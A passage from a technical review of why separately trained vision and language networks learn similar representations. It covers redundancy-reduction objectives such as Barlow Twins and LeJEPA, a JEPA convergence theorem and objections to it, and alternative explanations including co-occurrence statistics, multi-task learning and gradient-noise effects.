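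Their basic example has two features and a yes-or-no outcome. The stable feature always equals the outcome. The other feature, a shortcut, equals the outcome in one environment and the opposite of the outcome in another. Suppose the second environment occurs a tenth of the time, and a predictor uses only the shortcut without tracking the environment. Its best strategy is to assign a probability of 0.9 to the outcome that matches the shortcut. Encoding the outcomes then takes 0.47 bits per observation on average, or about 470 bits for 1,000 observations. A predictor that uses the stable feature needs bits only for learning the rule, and their total grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of observations.

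A large enough network could instead store a correction for each environment. If each correction takes c bits, and the model based on stable features takes K more bits to describe than the uncorrected shortcut model, the shortcut model with its corrections becomes the longer description after K/c environments. With K = 5,000 and c = 200, this happens after 25 environments. This assumes that the corrections have little in common. If one short rule generates them all, the corrected shortcut model stays shorter for many more environments.

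Dittrich and Kinne derive four predictions:

- Among systems with the same task, those that compress better for their size should lose less accuracy when conditions change.
- If shortcuts reverse between environments, the extra cost of relying on them should grow in proportion to the number of environments, once there are enough of them.
- The changes that a network learns to ignore should be the ones it met in training.
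- Systems that can act on their surroundings, or choose their own data, should rely less on shortcuts than systems that learn passively.

They specify results that would count against each prediction, such as a correlation below 0.2 across at least 50 trained networks for the first, but they report no experiments of their own. The evidence they cite, such as classifiers that fail when backgrounds or textures change, shows that networks learn shortcuts and fail because of them. It doesn't show that these failures make separately trained networks converge.

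The second prediction also depends on knowing the crossover point, K/c, which Dittrich and Kinne list as an open problem. They accept that large artificial networks can store corrections using few resources, so the crossover may lie beyond anything the networks meet in training. Unless researchers can estimate the crossover in advance, they could explain a network that keeps its shortcuts by saying it has not seen enough environments yet.

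The third prediction limits how much convergence to expect, because the information a network keeps should depend on the changes in its training data. A vision network trained on cropped and recoloured photographs learns to ignore position and colour. A language model is trained on text that varies in author, topic and style, which does not teach it to ignore the colour of a car when the text mentions it. If this is right, the two networks should form similar representations only of regularities that stay stable under both kinds of change.

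Even then, their kernels need not match. Dittrich and Kinne call a representation Z invariant if the outcome probabilities P(Y | Z) stay the same across environments, but they allow the values of Z to change. Any one-to-one transformation of Z also meets this definition, including the linear map that changed every text's nearest neighbour. If the principle is right, it could explain why vision and language networks both distinguish cars from churches, but not why a rotation nearly maps one image classifier's representation onto another's.

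## Training methods that include redundancy reduction, and their convergence proofs

Some methods for training networks without labels explicitly reward uncorrelated or independent units. If efficient coding makes networks converge, its effect should be easiest to see here, because the principle is part of the training objective. For one family of these methods, there is a proof that separately trained networks learn the same representation up to a rotation, whatever their modalities. But in both the proof and the experiments, convergence comes mostly from the choice of which inputs a network must treat as alike, not from redundancy reduction.

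### Barlow Twins

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, named their method after Horace Barlow. For each batch of photographs, it works as follows:

1. Make two distorted copies of every photograph by cropping it at random and sometimes flipping, recolouring or blurring it. The two copies are a positive pair.
2. Run both copies through the same network.
3. For every two output units i and j, compute Cᵢⱼ, the correlation across the batch between unit i's output for the first copies and unit j's output for the second copies.
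4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum is zero when every unit responds the same way to both copies, and the second is zero when different units are uncorrelated. A code with zero loss is therefore whitened and unaffected by the distortions.

To see what each part contributes, Zbontar and colleagues removed one sum at a time. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's representations to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories:

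| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both sums | 71.4% |
| Only the sum that makes copies agree | 57.3% |
| Only the redundancy sum | 0.1% |

Guessing would achieve an accuracy of 0.1 per cent. The redundancy sum alone doesn't require the network to represent the photograph. For example, units that responded only to the random distortions would satisfy it, because the two copies are distorted independently.

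Unlike an efficient code, Barlow Twins is designed to discard information. The distortions the researchers choose determine what it discards, and accuracy fell when they left some distortions out.

Its redundancy reduction is also limited. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) explains that the loss decorrelates units only in pairs, which can leave redundancy among larger groups. The loss also applies to 8,192 output units that researchers discard after training, not to the 2,048-unit layer they use. With 2,048 photographs in a batch, the correlations among 8,192 units can't all reach their targets, so the loss encourages whitening but doesn't guarantee it.

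### VICReg and LeJEPA

VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularization) takes its decorrelation method from Barlow Twins, according to the review *Self-supervised Learning in Remote Sensing* (2022). Its variance term keeps each unit's variance from shrinking, its invariance term pulls the two representations in a positive pair together, and its covariance term pushes the covariances between units towards zero.

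Balestriero and LeCun introduced LeJEPA in 2025. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that learns to predict one view's representation from another's, while a second loss term stops all representations from becoming equal. In LeJEPA, this term pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which follows the same bell curve in every direction. The units of such a code are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, and the code has the highest entropy that its variances allow. LeJEPA's target is therefore close to an ideal efficient code.

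Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, describe the second term, SIGReg. It projects a batch of representations u onto random directions a. For each direction, it compares the average of exp(it a·u) with exp(−t²/2), the value for a standard Gaussian, and adds up the squared differences over many values of t. If the projections match a standard Gaussian in every direction, the representations follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution.

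In practice, SIGReg only weakly enforces an isotropic Gaussian distribution. Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 representations, each with 64 units, that varied in only 32 dimensions, and arranged them to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted 90 per cent of these batches as isotropic Gaussian. Testing more directions did not make it better at rejecting them, but using larger batches did. The representations of networks trained with LeJEPA also had far fewer effective dimensions than units.

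The isotropic Gaussian may also be the wrong target. In an isotropic Gaussian, a representation's length is independent of its direction. But LeJEPA's prediction term penalises disagreement between views more when their representations are long, so it favours short representations for ambiguous photographs, whose views disagree most. Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate terms for length, direction and their independence. On 100 ImageNet categories, this raised accuracy from 78.9 to 80.0 per cent. Dropping the independence term made the code less factorial and raised accuracy further, to 81.0 per cent.

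### A theorem about separately trained networks

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* describes an idealised world with a finite number of states z, each with probability p(z). Modality m shows the state z as an observation gₘ(z), such as a photograph or a caption. Positive pairs come from a distribution π(z, z′), which gives the probability that a pair shows the states z and z′. A JEPA for modality m sees only the observations gₘ(z) and gₘ(z′), and minimises

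E ℓ(f(x), f(x′)) + Ω(f)

where f is the network's code, x and x′ are the observations in a pair, ℓ measures how much their representations differ, and Ω prevents collapse. Rotating the code changes neither term.

The theorem has three conditions:

- *One-to-one renderings.* Each state has exactly one observation in each modality, and different states never look the same.
- *Shared pairs.* All modalities have the same π.
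- *A unique optimum.* The best code is unique up to a rotation.

If all three hold, perfectly trained networks in any number of modalities have the same representation up to a rotation, and therefore the same kernel.

Since observations correspond one-to-one to states, choosing a representation for every photograph, or for every caption, amounts to choosing one for every state. The loss depends only on these choices and on π, so the photograph network and the caption network have the same set of best solutions. By the uniqueness condition, these solutions differ only by rotations.

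Uniqueness is also the third premise of the efficient-coding argument, so the theorem would be of little use if it only assumed it. Balestriero and LeCun prove it for one important case, in which Ω requires a whitened code and ℓ is the squared distance. Take any feature of the state with mean 0 and variance 1, and let μ be the correlation between its values in the two halves of a positive pair. The expected squared difference is then 2(1 − μ). The best code with k units therefore consists of the k uncorrelated features that positive pairs preserve best. Mathematically, these features come from the leading eigenvectors of the pair matrix

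K(z, z′) = π(z, z′) / √(p(z)p(z′))

after leaving out the one for a constant feature. If the features' correlations are μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, the code is unique up to a rotation whenever μₖ is strictly greater than μₖ₊₁. This difference is called the spectral gap.

Suppose there are four equally common scenes, showing a cat or a dog in a garden or a kitchen. The second view in each pair keeps the animal 90 per cent of the time and the place 70 per cent of the time, independently. The animal then has a correlation of 0.8 and the place 0.4. A third feature, which separates cats in gardens and dogs in kitchens from the other two scenes, has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A code with one unit has these losses, depending on what it encodes:

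| Pairs keep | Animal | Place | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal 90% of the time, the place 70% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.36 |
| The animal 70% of the time, the place 90% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.36 |
| Both, always | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of these units has mean 0 and variance 1, so whitening doesn't favour any of them. It only rules out the constant unit, which would otherwise always have zero loss. Whether the network encodes the animal or the place depends on which one stays the same within each training pair. If both always stay the same, neither whitening nor the pairs determine which one the network encodes.

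Whitening is still useful because it sets the scale of the chosen features, leaving only a rotation free. But other constraints can do this too. Balestriero and LeCun note that spectral contrastive learning also fits the theorem, though it has no explicit whitening requirement. Its best codes contain the same features at different scales, so its units can be correlated, but separately trained networks would still match up to a rotation. The theorem also doesn't require the code to preserve the whole input, since a code with k units drops every feature after the kth.

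### When pairs differ or contain nuisance

Real modalities do not have exactly the same positive pairs. For two whitened codes learned from different pairs, Balestriero and LeCun prove that the root-mean-square distance after the best rotation is at most

(2√2 / δ) · min(√k ‖K₁ − K₂‖₂, ‖K₁ − K₂‖_F)

Here δ is the spectral gap of K₂. The first norm is the largest difference between the pair matrices in any one direction, and the second combines the differences in all directions.

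This bound can easily be uninformative. Unrelated whitened codes with one unit each are √2 apart, so for one unit the bound is informative only if the pair matrices differ by less than half the gap. In the example, the matrices for the two sets of pairs that sometimes change the scene differ by 0.4, and the gap is also 0.4, so the bound rules nothing out. The codes are in fact unrelated, because one encodes the animal and the other the place. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance never exceeded 18 per cent of the bound. To apply the bound to real networks, researchers would have to estimate the pair matrices and their gaps.

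A real scene also has many possible photographs and captions. Balestriero and LeCun therefore add nuisance to each observation, such as a caption's wording or a photograph's viewpoint, and assume that it is independent between modalities. They define a score ρ for how much of a code the scene explains, which is 1 if the code depends on the scene alone. For any two whitened codes with k units,

smallest E‖Qf₁ − f₂‖² ≥ 2k(1 − ρ)

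where Q is a rotation and ρ is the lower of the two codes' scores. A rotation can't match one modality's wording to another's lighting, so every unit spent on nuisance reduces the possible agreement.

A network's training pairs determine which nuisance features it keeps. Two captions of the same scene by different people don't share wording, so a unit that encodes wording would have zero correlation across the pair. Two fragments of the same caption share wording, and if they preserve it better than they preserve the kth-best feature of the scene, the best code gives at least one unit to wording. Balestriero and LeCun call pairs of separate observations "good views" and pairs made from one observation "bad views". By this definition, the crops that Barlow Twins uses are bad views, because they come from the same photograph and so share its lighting and viewpoint.

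By the nuisance bound, preserving all the information in a caption, wording included, limits how well its code can match a photograph's.

### Captions as positive pairs

Balestriero and LeCun tested these predictions on Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. They trained an image network on 29,000 photographs and several text networks on the captions, without showing any network the other modality. The text networks had the same size but different training objectives. The neighbour score compares them with the image network on 1,000 test pairs, with k = 10:

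| Text network's training | Neighbour score |
|---|---|
| LeJEPA, pairs of different captions of one photograph | 0.062 |
| LeJEPA, pairs of fragments of one caption | 0.047 |
| Next-token prediction on single captions | 0.042 |
| Next-token prediction on two captions of one photograph | 0.043 |
| No training | 0.010 |

Both LeJEPA networks had the same redundancy term with the same weight, so the term can't explain the difference between them. It also gave the fragment network little advantage over next-token prediction, although those two networks differ in more than their loss, because a next-token network can use only the preceding words. Showing the next-token network two captions of the same photograph barely helped, so pairing the captions is not enough unless the network is also trained to represent them similarly.

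The match with the image network was still loose. After Balestriero and LeCun fitted a rotation on other pairs, the nearest caption in the caption-pair network's representation was the right one for 4.4 per cent of test photographs, against 0.1 per cent by chance. The correlation between the image and text representations fell from 0.70 along the text network's strongest direction to about 0.1 by the 60th. The theory predicts that directions separated by large gaps match best, but noise in the weaker directions would produce the same pattern.

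They also measured how much nuisance the text networks kept, using the 32 strongest directions of each representation and comparing them with DINOv2:

| Text network | Scene score ρ | Smallest possible error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption pairs | 0.80 | 12.6 | 33.5 |
| Caption fragments | 0.66 | 22.1 | 39.4 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.61 | 25.1 | 40.3 |

Unrelated representations would have an error of 64. The networks rank in the order the theory predicts, but even the caption-pair network's error is far above the minimum that its own nuisance would cause. DINOv2's nuisance could explain some of the remaining error, as could differences in which scene features the networks keep.

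Each video clip has many frames and several captions, so the training pairs could be varied for both the image network and the text network. The neighbour score was 0.067 when both networks learned from separate observations (different frames or different captions), 0.059 when only the text network did, 0.043 when only the image network did and 0.039 when neither did. DINOv2, which learned from crops, agreed more with an image network trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on frames (0.132). This supports the idea that networks agree more when their training pairs preserve the same information, even when that includes nuisance information.

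### Web-scale results

Balestriero and LeCun then trained a text network with 109 million parameters on the texts of 940 million web images. Each image had three texts, the original web text and two descriptions written by an image-captioning model. On the Wikipedia pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues used, the neighbour scores with DINOv2 were:

| Text network | Neighbour score |
|---|---|
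| 109 million parameters, pairs of different texts of one image | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.154 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.151 |
| 109 million parameters, next-token prediction on the same texts | 0.111 |
| 109 million parameters, pairs made from one text | 0.088 |

The smaller network also scored higher on CKA, with 0.507 against 0.418 for Qwen2.5. Training on different texts about the same image gave a neighbour score of 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, about the same as next-token prediction gave after 900 million. The researchers describe this as needing 42 times fewer samples, but they did not score the next-token network before 900 million, so it may have reached that level earlier.

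In this test, next-token prediction did better than the network trained with a redundancy term on pairs made from a single text. Alignment therefore does not require a redundancy term, and including one is not enough to beat a method without it.

The importance of the pairs is harder to isolate at this scale, because the captioning model adds information from images to the texts. Its vision component comes from CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions together. Runs with a smaller text network, with 33 million parameters, show how much the texts matter:

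| Texts available for each image | Pairs of different texts | Pairs made from one text |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and a paraphrase by a text-only model | 0.060 | 0.055 (web text only) |
| Two descriptions by the captioning model | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| Web text and both descriptions | 0.125 | 0.063 |

The runs in the first row used 2.24 million images, and the others used 50 million. Using different texts as pairs nearly doubled the neighbour score when the pairs could connect a web text to a description of what the image shows, but made little difference otherwise. It helped more consistently on a test of finding the right Flickr caption using a rotation. With the two descriptions, for example, it raised the success rate from 32.5 to 38.6 per cent.

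The experiments also don't isolate the redundancy term, because none of the comparisons removes it or replaces it with another way of preventing collapse while keeping the pairs the same. The largest network averaged 0.184 over three runs with the lower SIGReg weight, but scored 0.121 in one run with twice the effective weight. Balestriero and LeCun chose the lower weight for their later runs after seeing this result. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that stronger pressure towards an efficient code can reduce agreement.

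Two other tests give some support to the idea that the representations differ only by a rotation. Balestriero and LeCun trained a decoder to turn text representations into captions, then connected it to image networks through a map fitted on 30,000 Flickr pairs. On photographs from another collection, COCO, a rotation scored 0.802 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, against 0.635 for an unrestricted linear map. On Flickr, the linear map did slightly better, with 0.531 against 0.504. These results are consistent with a rotation relating the representations, but they could also arise because a rotation has less freedom to overfit the Flickr pairs.

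The other test was to find the rotation without any matching pairs. The network trained on pairs made from one text did much better than a network trained by next-token prediction on the same texts. On average, 2.6 per cent of candidates were closer than the correct match for the first network and 28.7 per cent for the second (chance is 50 per cent). The redundancy term may have helped, because next-token prediction determines the representation only up to an invertible linear map. But the language model Qwen3-8B reached 1.8 per cent, so next-token training can also produce representations that this method aligns well.

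### Li's objection about pairs that show the same state

Li (2026) argues in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that the most natural kind of good view violates the uniqueness condition. If both observations in a pair always show the same state, positive pairs preserve every feature of the state. The pair matrix is then the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1 and there is no spectral gap. Every whitened function of the state has zero loss, as the animal, the place and their combination did in the example.

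With n states and k units, the best codes form a set with k(n − 1) − k(k + 1)/2 dimensions, of which rotations account for only k(k − 1)/2. For 60 states and 8 units, the set has 436 dimensions, and rotations account for 28. Two of these codes can be completely unrelated if n − 1 is at least 2k. The best code is unique up to rotation only when k = n − 1, which is enough units to represent every feature of the state.

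The nuisance bound is the one main alignment result in the paper that still holds, because it doesn't require a gap. But it gives only a minimum error, which is zero for two codes that contain no nuisance, even if they are unrelated.

Li's mathematics is right, but it doesn't disprove the theorem, because the formal version allows pairs to show different, related states, and a gap can then exist. The objection does show that pairing two observations of one scene is not enough. Pairs must also connect different scenes, and in the same way in every modality. Balestriero and LeCun illustrate with an artificial world in which all the scenes within each of five classes are connected. On Li's reading of that world, the only useful gap comes after the fourth feature, and the code they test has exactly four units.

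Real captions complicate the objection, because one caption can fit many scenes. With perfect observations, both modalities have the same problem, which has no unique solution. Li proves that ambiguous captions can make the code unique again, even when every pair shows the same state. The loss then favours the features that captions convey more reliably. But ambiguous captions violate the one-to-one condition, and the features that captions convey best need not be the ones that photographs convey best. Each modality can therefore have a unique solution, but the two solutions may not match.

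All three runs of the largest network with the chosen SIGReg weight scored between 0.179 and 0.191 with DINOv2, so training evidently doesn't reach a random point in the 436 dimensions of solutions. A network tends to give similar texts similar representations, which could connect scenes that the pairs leave separate. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that training on finite data relies on such tendencies. But if these tendencies produce the agreement, the architecture and training procedure explain it at least as much as the theorem does.

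Neither this objection nor Xu's seems to have received a published reply. The original paper already concedes part of both, stating that no experiment exactly meets the theorem's conditions and that uniqueness under LeJEPA's full Gaussian target is an assumption.

### Xu's objection about the Gaussian target

*Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. Xu's simplest example has two scenes with two possible observations each. The two views in a pair are drawn independently from the same scene's observations, so the difference between those observations is pure nuisance. A one-unit code that depends only on the scene takes just two values, so it matches a bell curve poorly. A code that also depends on the observation, with values 0.1 and 1.3 for one scene and −0.1 and −1.3 for the other, matches it better.

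The second code has a prediction error of about 0.30, but its total loss is below 0.369. Every code that ignores the nuisance has a total loss above 0.417. Xu proves that every optimal code in this example keeps some nuisance. Swapping the values it assigns to one scene's two observations then gives another optimal code, and no rotation (here just a change of sign) turns one code into the other.

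In this case, efficient coding works against convergence. A Gaussian code uses all the capacity its variances allow, but two scenes provide too little variation to fill it. The loss therefore rewards the network for filling the rest with nuisance variation.

A larger example, with 513 scenes and 512 units, shows that optimal codes can keep nuisance even when exact whitening is required. Whitening and prediction alone would select a code that depends only on the scene. With the Gaussian term added, that code has a loss of 2.18, while a code made entirely of nuisance has a loss of 1.27. Xu proves that every optimal code in this example keeps some nuisance, though the guaranteed amount is just over 0.015 per cent of the variance. The scenes are also unevenly distributed, with two of them accounting for half of all observations.

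The objection applies to LeJEPA's Gaussian term, so it does not affect the theorem for codes that only have to be whitened. Even for LeJEPA, the conflict need not arise if the states are Gaussian. *DSReg* (2026) sketches a proof by Klindt and colleagues for this case. If each coordinate of the state has a correlation of r between the two views, with r between 0 and 1, then a linear feature also has a correlation of r, while a quadratic feature such as z² has only r². Linear features are the most predictable, and the Gaussian target restricts the best linear code to a rotation of the state.

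This also rules out the twisted codes that independence alone allows, because their units are nonlinear features of the state, which positive pairs preserve less well. But if r is 1, every feature is equally predictable, and Li's problem returns.

Real scenes fit neither Xu's few discrete states nor an exact Gaussian, so the size of the effect in practice has to be measured. The run with the doubled SIGReg weight is ambiguous evidence. Its neighbour score fell, as it would if the code had taken on more nuisance information, but it found the right Flickr caption about as often as the other runs did (47.7 per cent, against an average of 47.8). Das and Chaudhari's results suggest that trained networks stay well short of the Gaussian target, so neither Xu's optimal codes nor the theorem's describe them exactly.

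Xu also shows why a language model might keep information that a vision network cannot match. For example, a caption's wording helps to predict its next word but is useless for matching the caption to a photograph. In a small artificial task where the next token depended on both the scene and the nuisance, a whitened JEPA that learned mostly the scene gave a prediction loss of 0.674 with a linear readout, compared with 0.387 for a network trained to predict the token. When the token depended only on the scene, the JEPA did slightly better.

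## Other explanations of the convergence, and how to tell them apart

Separately trained networks could also learn similar representations for reasons that have little to do with redundancy. They may learn the same co-occurrence statistics, solve overlapping tasks, tend towards the same simple solutions, respond in the same way to the randomness of training, or have much the same training data. These explanations overlap, but they predict different changes in similarity when researchers vary one factor.

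### Shared co-occurrence statistics

Huh and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised world in which a finite set of events occurs in sequence and every event appears as exactly one observation in each modality. A contrastive network has to decide whether two observations occurred close together in time (a positive pair) or come from independent random moments (a negative pair).

Suppose a share q of the pairs is positive. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given pair is positive are

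q P(a, b) / ((1 − q) P(a) P(b))

where P(a, b) is the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b. The best possible network reports the logarithm of these odds. If it calculates its answer as the inner product of the two representations, then

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log [q / (1 − q)]

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The second term is the same for every pair, so the network's kernel is the table of PMI values plus a constant. Contrastive methods that pick the true partner from a list of candidates give the same kernel, up to a constant and a change of scale.

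If every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, two captions occur together exactly as often as the two photographs they describe. The PMI tables for photographs and captions are therefore identical, and so are the ideal networks' kernels.

Suppose the four scenes from the earlier example, a cat or a dog in a garden or a kitchen, are equally common. Suppose also that positive pairs keep the same animal 90 per cent of the time and the same place 70 per cent. If scenes were paired at random, each would follow any given scene a quarter of the time.

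| Second scene | Probability, given the first | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Same animal and place | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Same animal, other place | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Other animal, same place | 0.07 | −1.27 |
| Other animal and place | 0.03 | −2.12 |

Adding 0.60 to each value gives the kernel of a rectangle with corners at (±1.05, ±0.65), whose longer side separates cats from dogs. If positive pairs kept the place 90 per cent of the time and the animal 70 per cent, the longer side would separate gardens from kitchens instead, and the CKA between the two networks would be only 0.67. An efficient code for single scenes would not need to change, because each scene is equally common in both cases. For example, a whitened code with one unit for the animal and one for the place would form a square in both.

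The proof depends heavily on the one-to-one condition. If captions name only the animal, a language network cannot distinguish a cat in a garden from a cat in a kitchen, but a vision network can. Extra detail in captions is less of a problem. If the wording of each caption is independent of the wording of its partner, the wording cancels from the ratio and the PMI depends only on the events. Wording that both halves of a pair share does not cancel, which fits the weaker match that Balestriero and LeCun found for text networks trained on fragments of one caption. People also write about and photograph things in different proportions, so real co-occurrence tables would differ even if every caption were complete.

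The argument has two further gaps. Inner products can reproduce a PMI table exactly only under certain conditions, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the condition they prove sufficient is somewhat strict. Their derivation also applies to contrastive networks, whereas the language models in their test predict the next token.

Huh and colleagues illustrate the idea with colours. They took 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels from CIFAR-10 pictures, calculated the PMI of each pair of colours, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those with high PMI lay close together. They also put 20 colour words into short sentences, ran them through two text models, and arranged the words by the distances between their representations. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. This is evidence that pictures and text can contain similar statistics,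 but colour has only three dimensions, and the arrangement from pictures was based on counts of pixel colours rather than a trained network.

In a related result within text, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that a rotation can align word representations learned from different languages. Such agreement still depends on which words occur together. *Contextures* (2025), a paper on the theory of representation learning, objects that a shared representation across modalities "cannot be true for all contexts".

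### Shared tasks

Another explanation is that the more questions about the world a network has to answer, the fewer ways it can represent the world and still answer them all. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove a version of this in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*. In their setting, a system receives noisy measurements of D hidden numbers, such as a fruit's ripeness and calorie content, through sensors that may distort them in any reversible way. It has to answer N yes-or-no questions, each about whether some weighted sum of the hidden numbers exceeds a threshold, and it gives the correct probability for each answer.

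These probabilities reveal more than the answers do. Let μ be the best estimate of the hidden numbers, and let question i have weights cᵢ, of length 1, and threshold bᵢ. After t measurements with noise of standard deviation σ, the probability of a yes is

Φ((cᵢ·μ − bᵢ)√t / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. Inverting Φ gives the distance from μ to the boundary between yes and no. If the questions test at least D independent combinations, these distances determine μ, much as distances from a few landmarks determine a position on a map. For example, suppose two questions ask whether each of two hidden numbers is positive, and σ/√t is 0.1. Probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16 then mean that μ is (0.1, −0.1). Without noise, both probabilities would be 0 or 1 and would not show how far μ is from either boundary.

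The output functions that networks commonly use closely resemble Φ, so the scores that these functions convert into answers are approximately a linear function of μ. If the questions are random and far outnumber the hidden numbers, this linear function stretches all directions about equally. Two systems with entirely different questions would then have almost the same kernel, apart from an offset. The kernels agree because there are so many scores, and a hundred scores that describe two hidden numbers are highly redundant, so redundancy reduction plays no part in the agreement. But the proof covers only these scores, not earlier layers, and it requires all the questions to concern the same hidden numbers.

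Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested whether training networks on more tasks makes their representations agree more. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two of them are. The cities were identified by number, and the networks never saw their coordinates. Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently from one another. When each network learned two tasks, agreement rose substantially, even between networks with no task in common. CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers with two or three tasks per network. Poor performance doesn't explain the low agreement between single-task networks, because all but one of the tasks could be learned alone to high accuracy, and Park left the exception out of the averages.

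This is good evidence that the number of tasks matters. It is less informative about how far the effect extends, because all the networks had the same architecture, named the cities in the same way and needed to learn only two coordinates for each city.

The timing of convergence is harder to explain this way. Kapoor and colleagues argue that if networks agreed because few solutions perform well, agreement should grow as performance approaches its peak, but in image classifiers most of it appeared during the first pass through the data. The task could still have an early effect, since a first pass through ImageNet already includes more than a million labelled pictures. Kapoor and colleagues also found that agreement between Pythia language models peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly, even though the models' predictions kept improving up to 300 billion.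 Another difficulty, reported in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), is that language models agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) develop the argument in *Contravariance Theory* for networks with few or no spare units. Many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, to each unit. The next layer's response therefore bends at the inputs where a unit switches on, and an invertible linear map cannot remove or move these bends. If such maps relate two networks both before and after ReLU, the networks' units must switch on at the same inputs, so the units match one to one, up to scale.

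The theorem guarantees a match for at least a fraction m/d of the units, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that the task requires. If a task requires 100 units, the theorem guarantees a complete match for a layer of 100 but a match for only at least 10 per cent of the units in a layer of 1,000. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that in minimal networks, where layers have no more units than the task requires, a linear match at the last layer implies one at earlier layers.

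This could explain why Kapoor and colleagues found shared individual units in convolutional classifiers. They found none in vision transformers, perhaps because the activity they compared there does not pass through a nonlinear step unit by unit. However, both theorems assume a linear match in at least one layer, so they explain why agreement becomes stricter or spreads, but not how it arises. They also apply poorly to wide networks that have many more units than they need.

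### Larger networks and simpler solutions

Under Huh and colleagues' capacity hypothesis, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. They cite experiments on CIFAR-10 in which larger classifiers agreed more with each other. But the hypothesis requires different networks to have the same optimum, much as the efficient-coding argument does in its third premise. Extra units also give a network more ways to represent the same solution.

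*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) analyses this freedom in networks with one hidden layer. It proves that, within a broad class of weight changes that keep the output the same for every input, the changes affect the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. Two wide networks can therefore compute exactly the same function yet have nearly uncorrelated kernels. This freedom grows with the number of spare units.

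Huh and colleagues also propose that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. Among networks that compute the same function, a preference for small weights can favour some over others, but a preference for simple functions cannot. Theiss and colleagues establish conditions under which the solution with the smallest weights has a unique kernel, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output. This extends Braun and colleagues' result for linear networks.

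Noise in the weights has a similar effect. Braun and colleagues rebuilt trained digit classifiers to compute the same function with added, duplicated or rescaled units. When they added noise to the weights, the rebuilt networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, although duplication did less harm because it averages out some of the noise. A network that must tolerate such noise therefore works better without idle units, which is a limited form of efficiency. But as with small weights, the resulting kernel generally differs from a whitened one.

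### The randomness of training

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove that deep linear networks converge because of how they are trained. Stochastic gradient descent changes the weights after each small random batch of examples. With a small but finite step size η, this approximately minimises

average loss + η × average squared gradient

where the gradient is calculated separately for each example. The second term does not appear in the loss that researchers choose. It comes from taking finite steps on random batches.

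A linear network can double its hidden activity and halve the next layer's weights without changing its output. This halves the gradient for the first layer's weights and doubles it for the second's. If the squared gradients were 16 and 1, they become 4 and 4, so their sum falls from 17 to 8. Doubling the activity again would raise the sum to 17. The same argument applies to every direction in the hidden layer, so the extra term fixes the balance between the layers and leaves only a rotation undetermined.

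In the theorem, two networks can differ in depth, width, and the fixed invertible matrices surrounding their trained layers. They receive the same input x through different invertible linear transformations but learn the same labels, which are Tx plus noise independent of x. If both networks reach the minimum of the expression above, in the limit of small η, every layer of one has the same kernel as every layer of the other, up to scale.

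Let Σ be the covariance of x and N the covariance of the label noise. With the columns of V as the right singular vectors of N^(1/2)TΣ^(1/2), and S as the diagonal matrix of its singular values, the solution has the kernel

xᵀΣ^(−1/2) V S Vᵀ Σ^(−1/2) x′

The network in effect whitens the input, then gives each direction a variance that depends on the task and the label noise. This account overlaps with efficient coding because it also produces whitening, even though no term rewards it. But the kernel is fully whitened only when all the singular values are equal.

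If the labels are x itself and the label noise is equal in all directions, the kernel is xᵀΣ^(−1/2)x′. This is the half-whitened kernel that is best for a linear code with noisy output cells. If each network instead has to reproduce its own modality's input, the labels differ and the match fails, as it did for half-whitened codes in the two-sensor example. Ziyin and Chuang prove more generally that transforming the labels breaks the match, although transforming the inputs does not.

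They list several other conditions that break it:

- *Weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights. With weight decay and negligible gradient noise, every layer except the last depends on the modality's sensors.
- *Infinitely small steps without any penalty.* The network then keeps a trace of its starting weights.
- *Unstable solutions.* If the shared solution is too sensitive to small changes in the weights, training with finite steps cannot reach it.
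- *Information in only one modality*, if the labels depend on it.

Weight decay keeps weights small, which selects a unique kernel when two networks receive the same inputs. It could therefore produce agreement within a modality but not between modalities, which is roughly the pattern researchers observe.

The theorem shows that training can select one kernel even when almost every other perfect solution has a different one. The result doesn't depend on any of the explanations that Huh and colleagues propose, since there is one task and all the solutions compute the same function. But real networks are nonlinear, and they don't have the same kernel in every layer. Kapoor and colleagues found that layers match best with layers at a similar depth.

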